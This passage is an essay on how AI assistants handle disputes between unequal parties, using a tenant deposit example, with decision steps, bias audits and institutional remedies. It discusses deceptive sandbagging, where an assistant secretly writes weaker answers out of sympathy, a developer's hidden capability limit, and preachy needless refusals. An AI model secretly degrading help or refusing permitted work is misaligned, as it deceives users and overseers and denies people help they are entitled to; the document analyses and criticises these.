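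### Could helping the weaker side be uncontroversial?

Forethought's test is whether everyone benefits, so a drive to favour the weaker party cannot pass it in a zero-sum dispute, even though many people would agree that the strong should not crush the weak.

Suppose an assistant favours weaker parties, which gains them $100 per dispute on average and costs stronger parties $150, because some people with good claims now get worse letters. A user who is the weaker party in seven disputes out of ten gains 7 × 100 − 3 × 150 = $250 over those ten, and one who is the weaker party in six breaks even. The property company is the stronger party in nearly all of its 2,000 disputes a year, so it loses almost $300,000 a year. Even if stronger parties lost no more than weaker parties gained, the company would still have good reason to object, because it is nearly always the stronger party and would have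 few gains to offset its losses.

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose the basic principles of a just society without knowing their own place in it. A supporter of helping weaker parties could likewise ask people to choose a rule for assistants before they know whether they will be tenants or landlords. Many might then accept a rule that favors tenants, as a kind of insurance. This is a serious argument, but Rawls's method is controversial, and a developer that relied on it would be choosing a theory of justice for its users.

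People who all want to protect the weaker side can also disagree completely about which side that is, as in a planning dispute between two residents and a congregation.

So a general drive to favour the weaker party is controversial. Some narrower drives might not be, and they would often help weaker parties anyway. An assistant could suggest a settlement to whichever side consults it, since both can save the cost of going to court. It could also warn the company about a missed deadline. The warning helps the tenant, but the law has already settled who should have the money, and it may spare the company a penalty.

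A suggestion that the company explain tenants' rights in all its letters is harder to classify. If the law requires the explanation, few people could object. If it doesn't, and more tenants recover their deposits as a result, the company loses money. It would then see the suggestion as siding with the tenants, even though they would consider it fair. An assistant that raised the idea openly and accepted a refusal would do the company little harm, but a developer could not honestly say that the drive behind the suggestion benefits everyone.

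Drives to protect elections and courts are more likely to be widely accepted. Elections and courts let people correct whoever wins, so protecting them doesn't require deciding who is weaker. People will still disagree about cases such as an election map, where the tests for dangerous power can narrow the dispute but not end it.

If OpenAI added any of these drives to its Spec, their level of authority would matter as much as their wording. A suggestion to settle, written as a guideline, would stop applying whenever a user made clear that they wanted to fight. That is acceptable because the user is giving up a benefit of their own. A ban on helping to escape the control of courts would be useless as a guideline, since the people it is meant to stop would switch it off.

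## Choosing a response and checking it for bias

A developer with a threshold rule still needs a way to choose a response to a particular request. The following five questions, asked in order, will settle most requests. The developer can answer them for whole classes of requests when it writes its rules, so that the assistant has to work through them only in cases nobody foresaw.

1. Does the contest have fair rules? They are fair enough if both sides can take part and someone other than the likely winner can correct the result. A court usually qualifies. A complaints process in which the property company judges complaints against itself does not.
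2. Is there a problem with the goal, or only with a tactic? Keeping $2,400 for a wall that the tenant really ruined is a legitimate goal, even if the company wants to pursue it with a false threat.
3. How large would the effect be, and could anyone undo it? A single letter affects one tenant, who can still sue. A system that writes to 2,000 tenants a year needs more thought, and so does any plan that might weaken courts or elections.
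4. What would a refusal change? The principal may easily find the same help elsewhere, and the assistant may have misjudged who is in the right.
5. What is the least intrusive response that deals with the problem?

The order minimizes guesswork. An assistant can usually see a lie or an unlawful threat in the request itself, but it often lacks the facts to judge the size of an effect or what a refusal would change. It can decline to write a lie without estimating either. If the contest is fair, the tactics are honest and only one dispute is at stake, the assistant can help without asking who is richer. Wealth matters mainly when it stops the rules from working, for example because one side can't afford to answer the other.

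People will disagree about whether a contest is fair. Many landlords probably think New York's 14-day deadline is too short. But the first question is only whether both sides can be heard and somebody can correct the result, so the assistant does not have to decide whether the law is good.

| Response | When it fits | Example from the deposit dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Full help | The goal and the tactics are acceptable, although somebody will lose | An accurate letter about a ruined wall |
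| Help with a concern openly raised | The user may have overlooked something, but the decision is theirs | A draft reply, with a note that the company's list of deductions may have missed the legal deadline |
| Declining one tactic | The goal is acceptable but a method is not | The letter, without a threat to sue over damage that the company knows does not exist |
| Declining the task | The goal is unacceptable, or nothing useful remains without the bad tactic | A test of which wording makes the most tenants give up, including those with valid claims |

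Askell and colleagues tell Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, because it can deprive people of information or resources they need. They also hold Claude to a higher standard for what it adds on its own initiative than for what a user requests. By that standard, an assistant that turns one voicemail into "repeated attempts" unprompted is more at fault than one that does so at a user's request, although it should do neither.

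### Raising a concern without preaching

Helping while raising a concern is the easiest of the four responses to do badly. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative draft of guidance for developers, suggests that the assistant answer the user's question and raise anything further openly, with a phrase such as "One thing that I'll flag separately".

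In one of the draft's examples, a senator's aide asks which two or three of about a dozen health bills to prioritise. The senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state. Ideally, the assistant recommends bills on those criteria. It then mentions a pandemic preparedness bill that could matter enormously, while acknowledging that it probably meets neither criterion, and returns to the aide's question.

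Forethought suggests that the assistant should be more willing to raise a concern when more is at stake and when the user is likely to be receptive. One test is whether a person with integrity would feel they really ought to mention it. Another is whether the user would be grateful, now or in hindsight.

These tests can conflict when parties are competing. A company determined to keep a deposit may not welcome any mention of tenants' rights, yet the tenant may badly need the money. It helps to ask whether the user would learn anything new from the concern. The company would learn nothing new from "Please consider how difficult this may be for the tenant." But "Your list of deductions went out on day 20, and New York's limit is 14 days" is a fact it can check, and knowing it could save the company from a $4,800 penalty.

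The assistant should also be open about whose interests its advice serves. In another of Forethought's examples, an executive asks how to divide computing power between research teams. The assistant leans towards giving more to a safety team and explains that this is partly for the benefit of society. Likewise, an assistant that recommends a settlement partly to spare the tenant should tell the company that.

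If the user rejects the concern, Forethought wants the assistant to help anyway, unless the help would be harmful. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise leaves the decision to the user. In an example that Mowshowitz quotes, the model can point out that someone may regret sending an angry email, but it can't act as though they have already changed their mind.

That deference should stop if the company reads the note, accepts that it lost the right to the money by missing the deadline, and still wants a letter that discusses only the cleaning. It is then asking for help to keep money that legally belongs to the tenant, and the letter will work only if the tenant doesn't find out. The assistant should decline to write it and offer to draft a letter returning the deposit. If the company has a real argument that the deadline did not apply, the assistant can help make that argument instead.

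### Outspending a tenant in court

Suppose a tenant sues the company for the $2,400 deposit and argues that the company's $150 repainting charge is unlawful. The company tells an assistant that it has $20,000 for the case and wants to file enough motions and document requests to make the tenant run out of money.

The court has fair rules, and defending the charge is a legitimate goal. Outspending the tenant is not wrong in itself either, since the company could legitimately spend the whole $20,000 on a good expert. But the company has revealed that it wants these filings for the burden they impose, and the American Bar Association's rules forbid lawyers to use methods that have no substantial purpose other than to burden someone.

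The company has budgeted $20,000 to save $2,400, so it is probably protecting the repainting charge, which brings in $300,000 a year, or trying to deter other tenants from suing. Refusing may not stop the company, which can ask a law firm to write the same motions. But a lawyer would have to sign them and could face a penalty from the judge, which might make the firm more careful.

The assistant should therefore decline to write filings meant to exhaust the tenant. It can still help the company make its best argument for the charge, request the few documents that are relevant to it, and draft a settlement offer.

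Most companies would not state such a purpose. If this one only asks the assistant to draft a demand for five years of the tenant's bank statements, the assistant can ask what the statements would prove. If the answer is plausible, the assistant should help, and perhaps suggest a shorter period. The judge can hear from the tenant and narrow the demand further.

### Letters from invented citizens

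Suppose a landlords' association wants 4,000 letters to state legislators from small landlords who do not exist. The assistant can decline as soon as it reaches the question about tactics. It doesn't have to estimate how many votes the letters might change or consider whether another chatbot would write them. The association's goal, a 60-day deadline for returning deposits, is lawful, so the assistant can offer to write a submission in the association's own name, with real figures on how long inspections take.

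The association might reply that the 4,000 landlords are real members who have agreed to sign. The assistant can't check this, but it can choose a response that is reasonable whether or not the claim is true. It could write one letter that names the association as the organiser and leaves space for each member to describe their own experience. Someone could still forge the signatures, but one form letter that names its organiser would help a forger much less than 4,000 convincing personal stories.

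If the association instead asks for 4,000 fictional landlords "for a training exercise", the assistant has good reason to be suspicious. Askell and colleagues accept that Claude may stay wary for the rest of a conversation after someone reveals a harmful aim, even if the person then claims to be joking.

### A small union's bargaining plan

A union of 60 maintenance workers wants a tough negotiating plan for pay talks with the property company. It plans to open with a demand for 12%, strike in the last week of August, when many leases end, and tell the newspapers why it is striking. If the strike is lawful, the assistant should help fully. The company can refuse the demand, and the two sides will negotiate again when the agreement expires. The union chose the date to hurt the company, but it is applying pressure openly and without deception.

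Full help includes facts the union may not like. If each worker earns $900 a week, a three-week strike costs each of them $2,700. If the strike raises the settlement from 4% to 7%, each gains about $1,400 a year and needs nearly two years to recover the lost wages. The assistant might also suggest keeping an emergency crew for gas leaks and broken lifts, which would protect tenants and probably help the union keep their support. If the union wants to announce that 58 members voted to strike when only 35 did, the assistant should decline to write that.

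The union's size does not affect this answer. A union of 60,000 with the same plan should get the same help, and the company should get an equally good plan for resisting the demand. Neither side can therefore get better help by pretending to be weaker than it is. If Claude does the bargaining itself, Askell and colleagues want it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

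### Why secretly worse help is the worst response

An assistant that disapproves of a request could also write a deliberately weak answer and let the user believe it was the best it could do. Askell and colleagues call this deceptive sandbagging and want Claude to avoid it. Claude may keep its reasons for declining private, but it should be clear that it isn't helping.

An assistant may be tempted to weaken its help secretly because this can protect the opposing party better than an open refusal does. In the earlier example with efforts of 8 and 2, if the assistant openly refuses, the company uses a substitute that is almost as good and has an 88% chance of winning. If the assistant secretly provides help that multiplies the company's effort by only 1.2, the company has no reason to look elsewhere, and its chance is 83%.

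Secretly weak help also does more damage than an open refusal when the assistant is wrong, because the user doesn't know to look for help elsewhere. Suppose the assistant mistakes the tenant for the stronger party. Full help would have doubled the tenant's effort and given a 33% chance of winning. After an open refusal, the tenant goes to a free legal clinic that multiplies their original effort by 1.8, and the chance is 31%. With secretly weak help, the tenant never visits the clinic, and the chance falls to 23%.

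Secretly weakening a response is also a different kind of failure from helping too readily. In case studies of current models, Anthropic distinguishes harmful compliance, in which a model follows a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions. An assistant that secretly weakens a landlord's letter out of sympathy for tenants has moved from the first problem to the second, and its developer would have to wonder what else it hides.

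A developer can also weaken a model's answers deliberately. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a safety disclosure. According to the card, the model would give less effective help with developing frontier language models, and users would not see when this happened. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers objected within hours. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker. It expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

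Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, so "power imbalance increases". The hidden limit would have helped a leading company against its rivals, the opposite of what someone trying to protect weaker parties intends.

Anthropic apologised the next day and agreed to make the limit visible. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, it promised that flagged requests would go to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that users would see this every time. It also warned that harmless requests might trigger the safeguard more often while the company made improvements.

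*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) gives the best argument for secrecy. People who want to defeat a safeguard can send many versions of a request and learn from each warning, but they learn much less from a slightly worse answer. The essay also raises the question of why, if secrecy works so well, Anthropic did not use it for cyberattacks and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous. The argument for secrecy is even weaker for a landlord's letter, because few landlords will run thousands of automated tests to find out what an assistant refuses.

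Secrecy also stops users from correcting the developer's mistakes, because they can't report a false alarm they can't see. The hidden limit could also spread to other subjects without outsiders noticing. One reader of the essay was checking the mathematics in a published paper when Fable switched to Opus 4.8. The work was still good, and the reader would not have known about the switch without the notice.

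Anthropic's written rules did not prevent the hidden limit. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* explains that the limit plausibly contradicted Claude's constitution, but Anthropic applied it to the running system without changing the constitution. The same methods could weaken answers for one political party, one demographic group or one person, and governments might press developers to use them. Forethought proposes that developers promise not to make undisclosed changes of this kind and publish a "system spec" covering the whole product. An employee who saw a violation could then point to a clear promise. Forethought admits that such promises offer rather weak protection until outsiders can verify them.

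### An audit with matched prompts

Anyone with access to an assistant can test whether it favours one side by sending it pairs of requests that differ only in which party is stronger. For example, a landlord has dated photographs of a damaged wall and wants help replying to a former tenant who is claiming $2,400. In one version, the landlord has 8,000 flats and the tenant is a student without a lawyer. In the other, the landlord has one flat and the tenant is a solicitor. The tester sends each version in a new conversation so that the first answer cannot influence the second.

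Suppose an auditor sends 200 such pairs and counts the refusals.

| | Refused for the weaker user | Helped the weaker user |
|---|---|---|
| Refused for the stronger user | 4 | 20 |
| Helped the stronger user | 4 | 172 |

The assistant refused 24 of the 200 stronger users, or 12%, and 8 of the 200 weaker ones, or 4%. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can ignore the 176 pairs in which both users got the same treatment and look at the 24 in which they did not. If strength made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4, in either direction, is

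2 × 12,951 / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.0015

Chance is therefore a poor explanation, if the pairs are independent. If the auditor produced the 200 pairs by rewording 20 basic requests ten times each, the 20 refusals might come from only two requests, and the evidence would be much weaker. A small audit can also miss a real bias. If only five pairs had differed, even a 5–0 split would have given a p-value of about 0.06.

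The result shows that the assistant treated stronger users differently, but not whether it should have. Some of the 20 requests might have come from dominant firms that wanted to offer loyalty rebates, which European law treats differently when a small firm offers them. The versions may also differ in more than the user's strength, since a plan for 8,000 apartments affects more people than a plan for one. But if the 20 requests were for single honest letters, the assistant has broken a threshold rule.

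The auditor should therefore decide before the test which pairs deserve different treatment, and count them separately. Suppose 14 of the 20 refusals fall into that group. The other pairs split 6 to 4, which could easily happen by chance. An auditor who chose the group after seeing the results could too easily explain away an unwelcome result.

Equal refusal rates would not prove that an assistant is fair either. It might refuse both sides far too often, or write both letters but make one worse. The auditor can remove details that reveal which user was stronger, then ask graders to score the letters for accuracy, strength of argument and missing points. The graders could be people or other models, but a model might share the bias the auditor is looking for.

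### Adherence to written rules and signs of failure

*SpecEval* tests whether models follow their developers' published rules. One model writes prompts that test a rule, the model under test answers them, and a judge model decides whether each answer follows the rule. For the main scores, the tested model judges its own answers. The researchers reasoned that a developer's model should at least satisfy its developer's rules in its own judgment. Anthropic's model scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64. The researchers chose prompts that would produce a range of good and bad answers, so these scores do not measure how often the models broke rules in ordinary use.

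An AI judge can apply a rule too literally. One OpenAI rule told models to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, although that might have saved a life. A rule against exhausting an opponent in court could lead to a similar mistake if an AI judge penalised helping with any motion against a poor tenant, even a sound one. People need to read a sample of the judgments before a developer trains a model on them.

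An assistant could also get a perfect score on tests of adherence to its written rules and still favour weaker parties, if no rule mentions them. Developers can use matched prompts to find such a preference, and adherence tests to find an assistant that breaks its rules equally for everyone. They need both to find the most likely failures.

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| False claims of weakness | After a refusal, users try again as "a small landlord with one flat", and it works | Add that sentence to otherwise identical requests |
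| Political favouritism | One party's candidates get more refusals, weaker arguments or more factual errors | Exchange the parties while keeping the task equally difficult |
| Needless warnings | Simple, lawful letters come with moral advice or facts the user already knows | Count the warnings that tell the user something new |
| Quality that drops without notice | The assistant accepts both sides' requests, but graders prefer one side's answers | Score the answers without knowing whose they are, and repeat after every product update |

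Refusals can also include needless warnings. In *SpecEval*, the Claude models did better than OpenAI's own models on OpenAI's rules overall, but they did poorly on the rule that refusals should be short and never preachy. Many of their refusals were long and included comments that a user could take as judgmental.

Tests for political bias need particular care, because two policies are rarely equally easy to defend. An assistant may write a better speech for one candidate because the evidence for that candidate's policy is stronger. An auditor can reduce this problem by giving both candidates the same policy and changing only the party, or by asking supporters of each side whether the speech makes their best case.

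A hidden drop in quality is the hardest failure to find, especially if it affects few people. If it affects 0.03% of conversations, as Anthropic expected for Fable's limit, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 74% chance of including no affected ones. The auditor would do better to test subjects in which the developer has a stake, such as complaints against it or campaigns for laws it opposes. These tests should use the finished product, because a developer can change the answers users see without retraining the model.

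## Reducing the imbalance outside the conversation

Even a perfectly even-handed assistant can leave the tenant facing a much stronger company. One response is that legislatures, courts and public services should close this gap, while assistants serve whoever asks.

### A division of labour

Rawls defended a similar division of labor for people. He thought that if laws and taxes keep background conditions fair, individuals can pursue their own aims within the rules without working out how each bargain affects society as a whole. An assistant has even more reason to leave that calculation to others, because it usually hears from only one side.

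Institutions can also do things that no adviser can. Since 2007, most landlords in England who take a deposit have had to protect it through a government-approved scheme. In one version, the scheme holds the money and an adjudicator can decide any dispute over who gets it. The landlord doesn't have the deposit, so he or she gains nothing by stalling. An assistant couldn't remove that incentive to stall by writing a letter for the tenant or by refusing to help the landlord.

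The argument is weaker where institutions work badly. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) warns that technology may change much faster than institutions can adapt. In the earlier example, the company improved its effort by 5% a year relative to its tenants'. If a legislature takes five years to respond, the company's chance of winning will have risen from 80% to 84% by then. An institution may also be captured, meaning it serves the industry it is supposed to oversee. For example, a housing regulator is unlikely to act against a landlords' association that helps to choose it.

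Sometimes no institution has dealt with the problem. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) point out that American courts still apply laws written for older kinds of software to AI agents, which act online for their users. Websites can block these agents, often secretly. In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose agents shop for people, a federal court seems to be moving towards a rule that an agent needs the website's permission as well as the user's. Under such a rule, the property company could use its own agents while blocking its tenants' agents from its claims website.

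When an institution fails, a developer does not gain the facts or the public mandate that the institution was meant to have. If a court is only slow, the assistant can still help with an honest letter, since a later ruling can correct the result. But the division of labour does not justify disabling the institutions it relies on, for example by secretly paying the adjudicator. Where no outsider can correct the result, a developer has reason to set a lower threshold for weighing the imbalance.

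### Unequal agents

Sharp and colleagues define agentic inequality as the differences in power and outcomes that may result from unequal access to AI agents and from differences in the agents' quality and number. The number of agents matters even when they are equally good, because the company can run 2,000 copies while the tenant has little use for a second one.

Remedies differ in who pays for them and in whether they help when the gap lies in money or alternatives as well as advice.

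| Remedy | Who would pay | Who could evade it | Gap in money | Gap in alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free baseline assistant | Taxpayers, or developers that offer free accounts | Anyone who buys a better one | Saves the cost of advice | Helps if it finds other options or organises people |
| Publicly funded help in court | Taxpayers, or the losing side | Companies that move disputes out of court | Helps directly | Makes going to court a better alternative |
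| Agents of similar ability | Marketplaces and their users | Parties that disguise a strong agent | No help | No help |
| Disclosure of the other agent's strength | Developers or independent testers | Parties that change agents after the test | No help | Helps only people who can go elsewhere |
| Limits on both sides | Courts and regulators that enforce them | Parties that move the work somewhere without a limit | Makes extra money less useful | No help |
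| Confidential intermediary | The parties, a marketplace or a court | Either party, by declining | Little help | Little help |

### A free assistant for everyone

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice requires everyone to have an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people have better ones. A government could run a public assistant or subsidise private ones. South Korea is about to try something close to this with a free, unlimited chatbot for all 52 million residents, with at least half of the service planned to run on domestic models (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*). The chatbot will help with government services, including taxation, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026).

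Making an assistant free doesn't ensure that people use it. President Lee Jae-myung has warned that the public will not stay with the Korean service unless it is clearly better than private products, 吳 (2026) reports in *南韓推全民免費公共AI 串聯行政服務搶攻數位轉型*.

The assistant also has to serve the user's interests. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* that consortiums led by Kakao, KT and SK Telecom will run the Korean service. KT and SK Telecom are phone companies, so a customer disputing a phone bill might be asking the opposing party's assistant for help. Someone disputing a tax bill would have a similar worry about the government. Sharp and colleagues add that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and worsen inequality. Subsidies that people can spend on any assistant would reduce both problems, though someone would still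 have to check that the assistants were good enough.

Cheap agents may not represent people reliably. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 openly available models that negotiated refunds, bills, deposits and similar matters for a simulated person. Depending on the model, they reached the right outcome without breaching the person's limits, permissions or confidences in 6% to 75% of cases. Nearly half of the agreements they made breached at least one duty. The best current assistants would probably do better, because the opponents in the test exploited every disclosed weakness and the models did little or no step-by-step reasoning.

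Liu also measured how much an agent loses by making a common mistake, revealing its user's limit. A simple rule-based agent that kept the limit secret gained, on average, 70% of what was available above it. When the agent added one sentence revealing the limit, it gained nothing. A public assistant could guard against some failures with little effort. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check for loss-making contracts when weaker models bargain.

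Even a good free assistant leaves a gap if the company buys a better one. Suppose a premium system triples the company's effort from 8 to 24. A tenant with no assistant has a 2/26 = 8% chance of winning, and one whose free assistant doubles their effort has a 4/28 = 14% chance. The free assistant nearly doubles the tenant's chance but doesn't restore the 20% they had before either side used AI.

A baseline assistant could do more to improve people's alternatives by bringing them together. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition to bargain with a polluting factory. Tenants' agents could similarly help them share the cost of a test case against the $150 repainting charge. But landlords could use such a system to agree on rents, so competition law would still have to distinguish a tenants' union from a cartel.

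### Paying for help in court

Public money can pay for a lawyer, an expert or lost wages, none of which an assistant can provide. In the earlier example, going to court was worth $900 to the tenant, after $300 in costs. If the state pays those costs, going to court is worth $1,200, and the tenant can refuse any lower offer. The funding therefore helps even if the case settles, because the settlement that splits the gains evenly rises from $1,500 to $1,650.

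The tenant still has to know the help exists and bring the dispute to court. A company can avoid much of the effect by persuading people to drop their claims early or requiring private arbitration where the law allows it. The help also has to suit the procedure, since the offer of a lawyer made a clear difference in Manhattan's housing court but not in the unemployment appeals.

Funding a lawyer for every $2,400 dispute would be expensive. A court could instead give everyone an AI assistant for the paperwork and reserve lawyers for hearings and difficult cases. This would come closer to equality of arms than a chatbot alone, because a lawyer could question a witness or catch a procedural mistake.

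### Matching agents and disclosing their strength

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, by Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), suggests that agents carry credentials describing their capabilities. Independent clearinghouses would handle transactions between agents, and people could tell their own agents to deal only with equally capable ones. In a marketplace like Project Deal, that instruction would stop a buyer represented by Opus from bargaining against a seller represented by Haiku.

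A general capability score would be a poor basis for matching, because even copies of the same model don't always split the gains evenly. When Liang and Xu had models bargain with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. A clearinghouse would need to test how well agents bargain as both buyers and sellers, and repeat the tests after updates. A company could still hide its agent's ability during a test or switch to a better agent afterwards.

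Matching could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. If people with strong agents have to avoid people with weak ones, someone who can only afford a weak agent might be unable to deal with the best employers or buyers. Matching also can't help in a deposit dispute, because the tenant has to deal with the landlord who holds the money. Pattison and colleagues mention both matching and baseline services as possible remedies but don't expect the problem to be easy to solve.

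Telling people how strong the other agent is would let them decide how to respond. It might have helped the Project Deal participants who didn't notice they had the weaker model. A seller who learns that the buyer's agent usually gets prices 12% lower can borrow a better agent or sell to someone else.

The same information could frighten a tenant who has no other source of help. If 5% of the company's 2,000 departing tenants gave up after reading that its agent was far stronger than theirs, and each would otherwise have recovered $1,500, the company would gain $150,000 a year, so it might advertise the score. The warning would be more useful if it came with an offer of free help.

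### Limits that bind both sides

A tribunal could limit each side to ten pages, or a regulator could cap how many agents a company may use against one person. Sharp and colleagues worry that caps on agents could hold back innovation. A page limit is much less intrusive because it doesn't restrict what people do outside the tribunal.

Suppose the company's premium system and the tenant's free assistant have raised their efforts to 24 and 4. If all that effort goes into documents, and the tribunal's page limit caps each side at 6 units, the company's chance of winning falls from 86% to 60%. Banning AI instead would return the efforts to 8 and 2 and leave the company with an 80% chance, because it would still have its lawyers. A page count is also much easier to check than whether somebody used AI.

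The company would respond by spending more on whatever the tribunal didn't limit, such as experts or preparation for the hearing. A strict limit can also hurt a tenant whose case is unusually complicated, so the tribunal needs the power to make exceptions.

### One confidential adviser for both parties

Evenly matched agents can still make bad deals. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of AI agents reached agreement 96% of the time, but the average deal lost about a fifth of the joint value available. In 77% of the deals, the agents failed to get the best result on an issue where both sides wanted the same thing. Someone who knows what both sides want could point out the better result.

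Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested this idea with people. An information fiduciary is a third party that receives private information and must not use it against the person who shared it. Their fiduciary was an AI system that owed duties to both sides and began work only after the two sides had made a deal, a method that the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985. A buyer with an urgent deadline has good reason to hide it while the price is open, since the seller might demand more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can mention the deadline more safely and may learn that the seller also wants to finish quickly.

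In January 2026, Yang and Nyarko recruited American adults online and paired them to negotiate the sale of a web domain. One played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. Each participant received $3, plus up to $3 more depending on how good the final agreement was for them. Of the 344 people who negotiated, 319 reached an agreement and answered the main survey question.

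Pairs in the control group kept their original deal. In the other group, GPT-4.1 read the deal and the conversation, then interviewed each person privately for about three minutes. It did not see their confidential instructions unless they shared them. A second step used both interviews to draft a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both people accepted it.

Both people accepted in 65 of the 75 pairs with complete data, only one accepted in nine, and neither did in one. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the final agreement averaged 5.64 with the intermediary and 4.90 without it, a difference of 0.74 points (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11). With the intermediary, fairness ratings were 0.71 points higher, and people were more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the other side was satisfied. They did not find the agreements significantly clearer.

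The intermediary left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. It mostly added terms about when the buyer would pay, who would transfer the domain and who would cover the fees. Only 12 of the 75 original deals included anything besides a price, but all of the new proposals did.

These results are encouraging but don't establish how much value the new terms created. Yang and Nyarko tested one invented sale with small stakes, and nobody had to carry out the agreement. The control group didn't talk to an AI afterwards, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention or from being told that the system looked for "win-win improvements". Acceptance shows that both people thought the new deal was at least as good, which is weaker evidence than a measured gain.

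The experiment also gives little reason to expect the intermediary to correct a power imbalance. Suppose the tenant has accepted a refund of $950, and the intermediary adds a truthful reference worth $200 to the tenant. The deal is now worth $1,150 to the tenant, but an even split would have given them $1,500. Because both sides must accept any change, the company can refuse to return more money, just as the tenant can refuse a worse deal.

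Legal scholars also disagree about whether a business can be loyal to its users while serving its shareholders. Yang and Nyarko think this conflict matters less when an intermediary serves two people in one transaction and doesn't profit from their information. But a provider that charged for each case would still have a reason to please the company, because the company would bring it far more disputes than any tenant would. A court or public body could pay the provider instead.

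Even a publicly funded intermediary would have to choose what to do with a secret that decides the case. If the company admits in confidence that its list of deductions went out on day 20, the intermediary can't keep that from the tenant and still serve the tenant well. It could announce beforehand that it will tell both sides about any legal deadline that might affect their deal, but companies that had missed one would then have a good reason to decline its help.
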